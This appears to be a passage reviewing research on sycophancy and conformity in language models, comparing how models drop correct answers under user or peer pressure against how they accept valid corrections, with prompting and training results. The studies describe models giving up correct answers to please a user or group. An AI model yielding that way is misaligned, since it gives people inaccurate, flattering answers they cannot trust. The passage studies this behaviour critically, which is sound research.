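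If giving in is sometimes right, a developer can't judge a model only by how rarely it gives in. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, but half of those suggestions corrected wrong answers. When the same suggestions came from a trustworthy source, Opus still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet adopted 98%. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy made the models less likely to adopt suggestions from either the user or the trustworthy source.

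Ma and colleagues tested whether training has the same side effect. They gave four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters an unsupported objection after each right answer and a reference note supporting the right answer after each wrong one. Before any training, the models abandoned between 17% (Qwen3-8B) and 74% (Llama 3.2 3B) of their right answers on average, and corrected 54–64% of their wrong ones. When the same note began with "I think", they corrected only 40–56%. If the models had mainly been trying to please the user, adding "I think" should have led to more corrections.

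The researchers then trained the models to prefer keeping right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking set, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's unsupported yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but also reduced its use of the notes by 53.7 points. On PopQA, the same training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and raised the use of notes by 9.6, so it doesn't always make models use the notes less. Training on both goals together helped, but every model still showed a trade-off on at least one of the four question sets. A loss of only 3 points on one of two measures can count as a trade-off.

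Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off to neurons involved in both yielding and using evidence. On one question set, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding were also among the 50 most involved in using evidence. But they identified both groups of neurons by comparing conversations that had a second message with conversations that had none, so some of the overlap may come from neurons that respond to any new message.

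The study did not measure confidence, which could also explain part of the trade-off. The training may have enlarged the models' leads, as Yao and colleagues found for later training in general, so that objections and good evidence both overturned fewer answers. If so, a developer who used this training to make a model more discerning would only make it more stubborn.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) examined the same problem with pressure from other models instead of a user. They told 23 open models that a group of peers unanimously preferred a different answer. They measured Resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when the group is wrong, and Receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when the group is right.

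The researchers tested five ways of prompting models to resist pressure while answering immediately. The strongest, called Reflection, raised Resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered Receptivity by 15.3. To avoid this drop in Receptivity, the researchers wrote another prompt that told the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name. That prompt raised Resistance by 4.9 points but still lowered Receptivity by 10.7. On each of the three question sets, Receptivity fell as Resistance rose, and the results for the five methods and the unmodified models lay close to a single line (R² between 0.80 and 0.90).

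We would expect this if the models decide by their own confidence. Suppose a model follows the group whenever its confidence is below some threshold. Resistance is then the share of right answers with confidence above the threshold, and Receptivity is the share of wrong answers with confidence below it. Raising the threshold lowers Resistance and raises Receptivity, and the area under the curve that plots one against the other is the AUROC of the model's confidence. Calibration helps in choosing the threshold, but only a better ranking of right answers above wrong ones can improve the trade-off.

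If a model were equally likely to switch whether it was right or wrong, its Resistance and Receptivity would add up to 100%. Without any special prompt, the models' total was about 135% on MMLU, 111% on GPQA, and 112% on SimpleQA, a set of obscure facts. On the two harder sets, the models were only slightly better than chance at telling when to follow the group. They kept just 18% of their right answers on SimpleQA. This apparently extreme conformity to a unanimous group is a sensible policy for models that got only 9.4% of the questions right to begin with.

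Reasoning before answering was the only method that improved both measures, and it did so only where the model could work out the answer for itself. On mathematics and physical science subjects in MMLU, it raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that mostly require recall, neither measure changed clearly. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into these two groups after seeing the overall pattern, but a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

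Lee reaches a similar conclusion about user objections, arguing that the tension between resisting pressure and accepting correction comes partly from cutting the model's reasoning short. With replies limited to 96 tokens, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect on either behavior. Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters. The objection contained no information, so any correction had to come from the model reconsidering the question. A model that corrects itself this way has a good reason to change its answer, but that reason is its new reasoning, not the user's disagreement.
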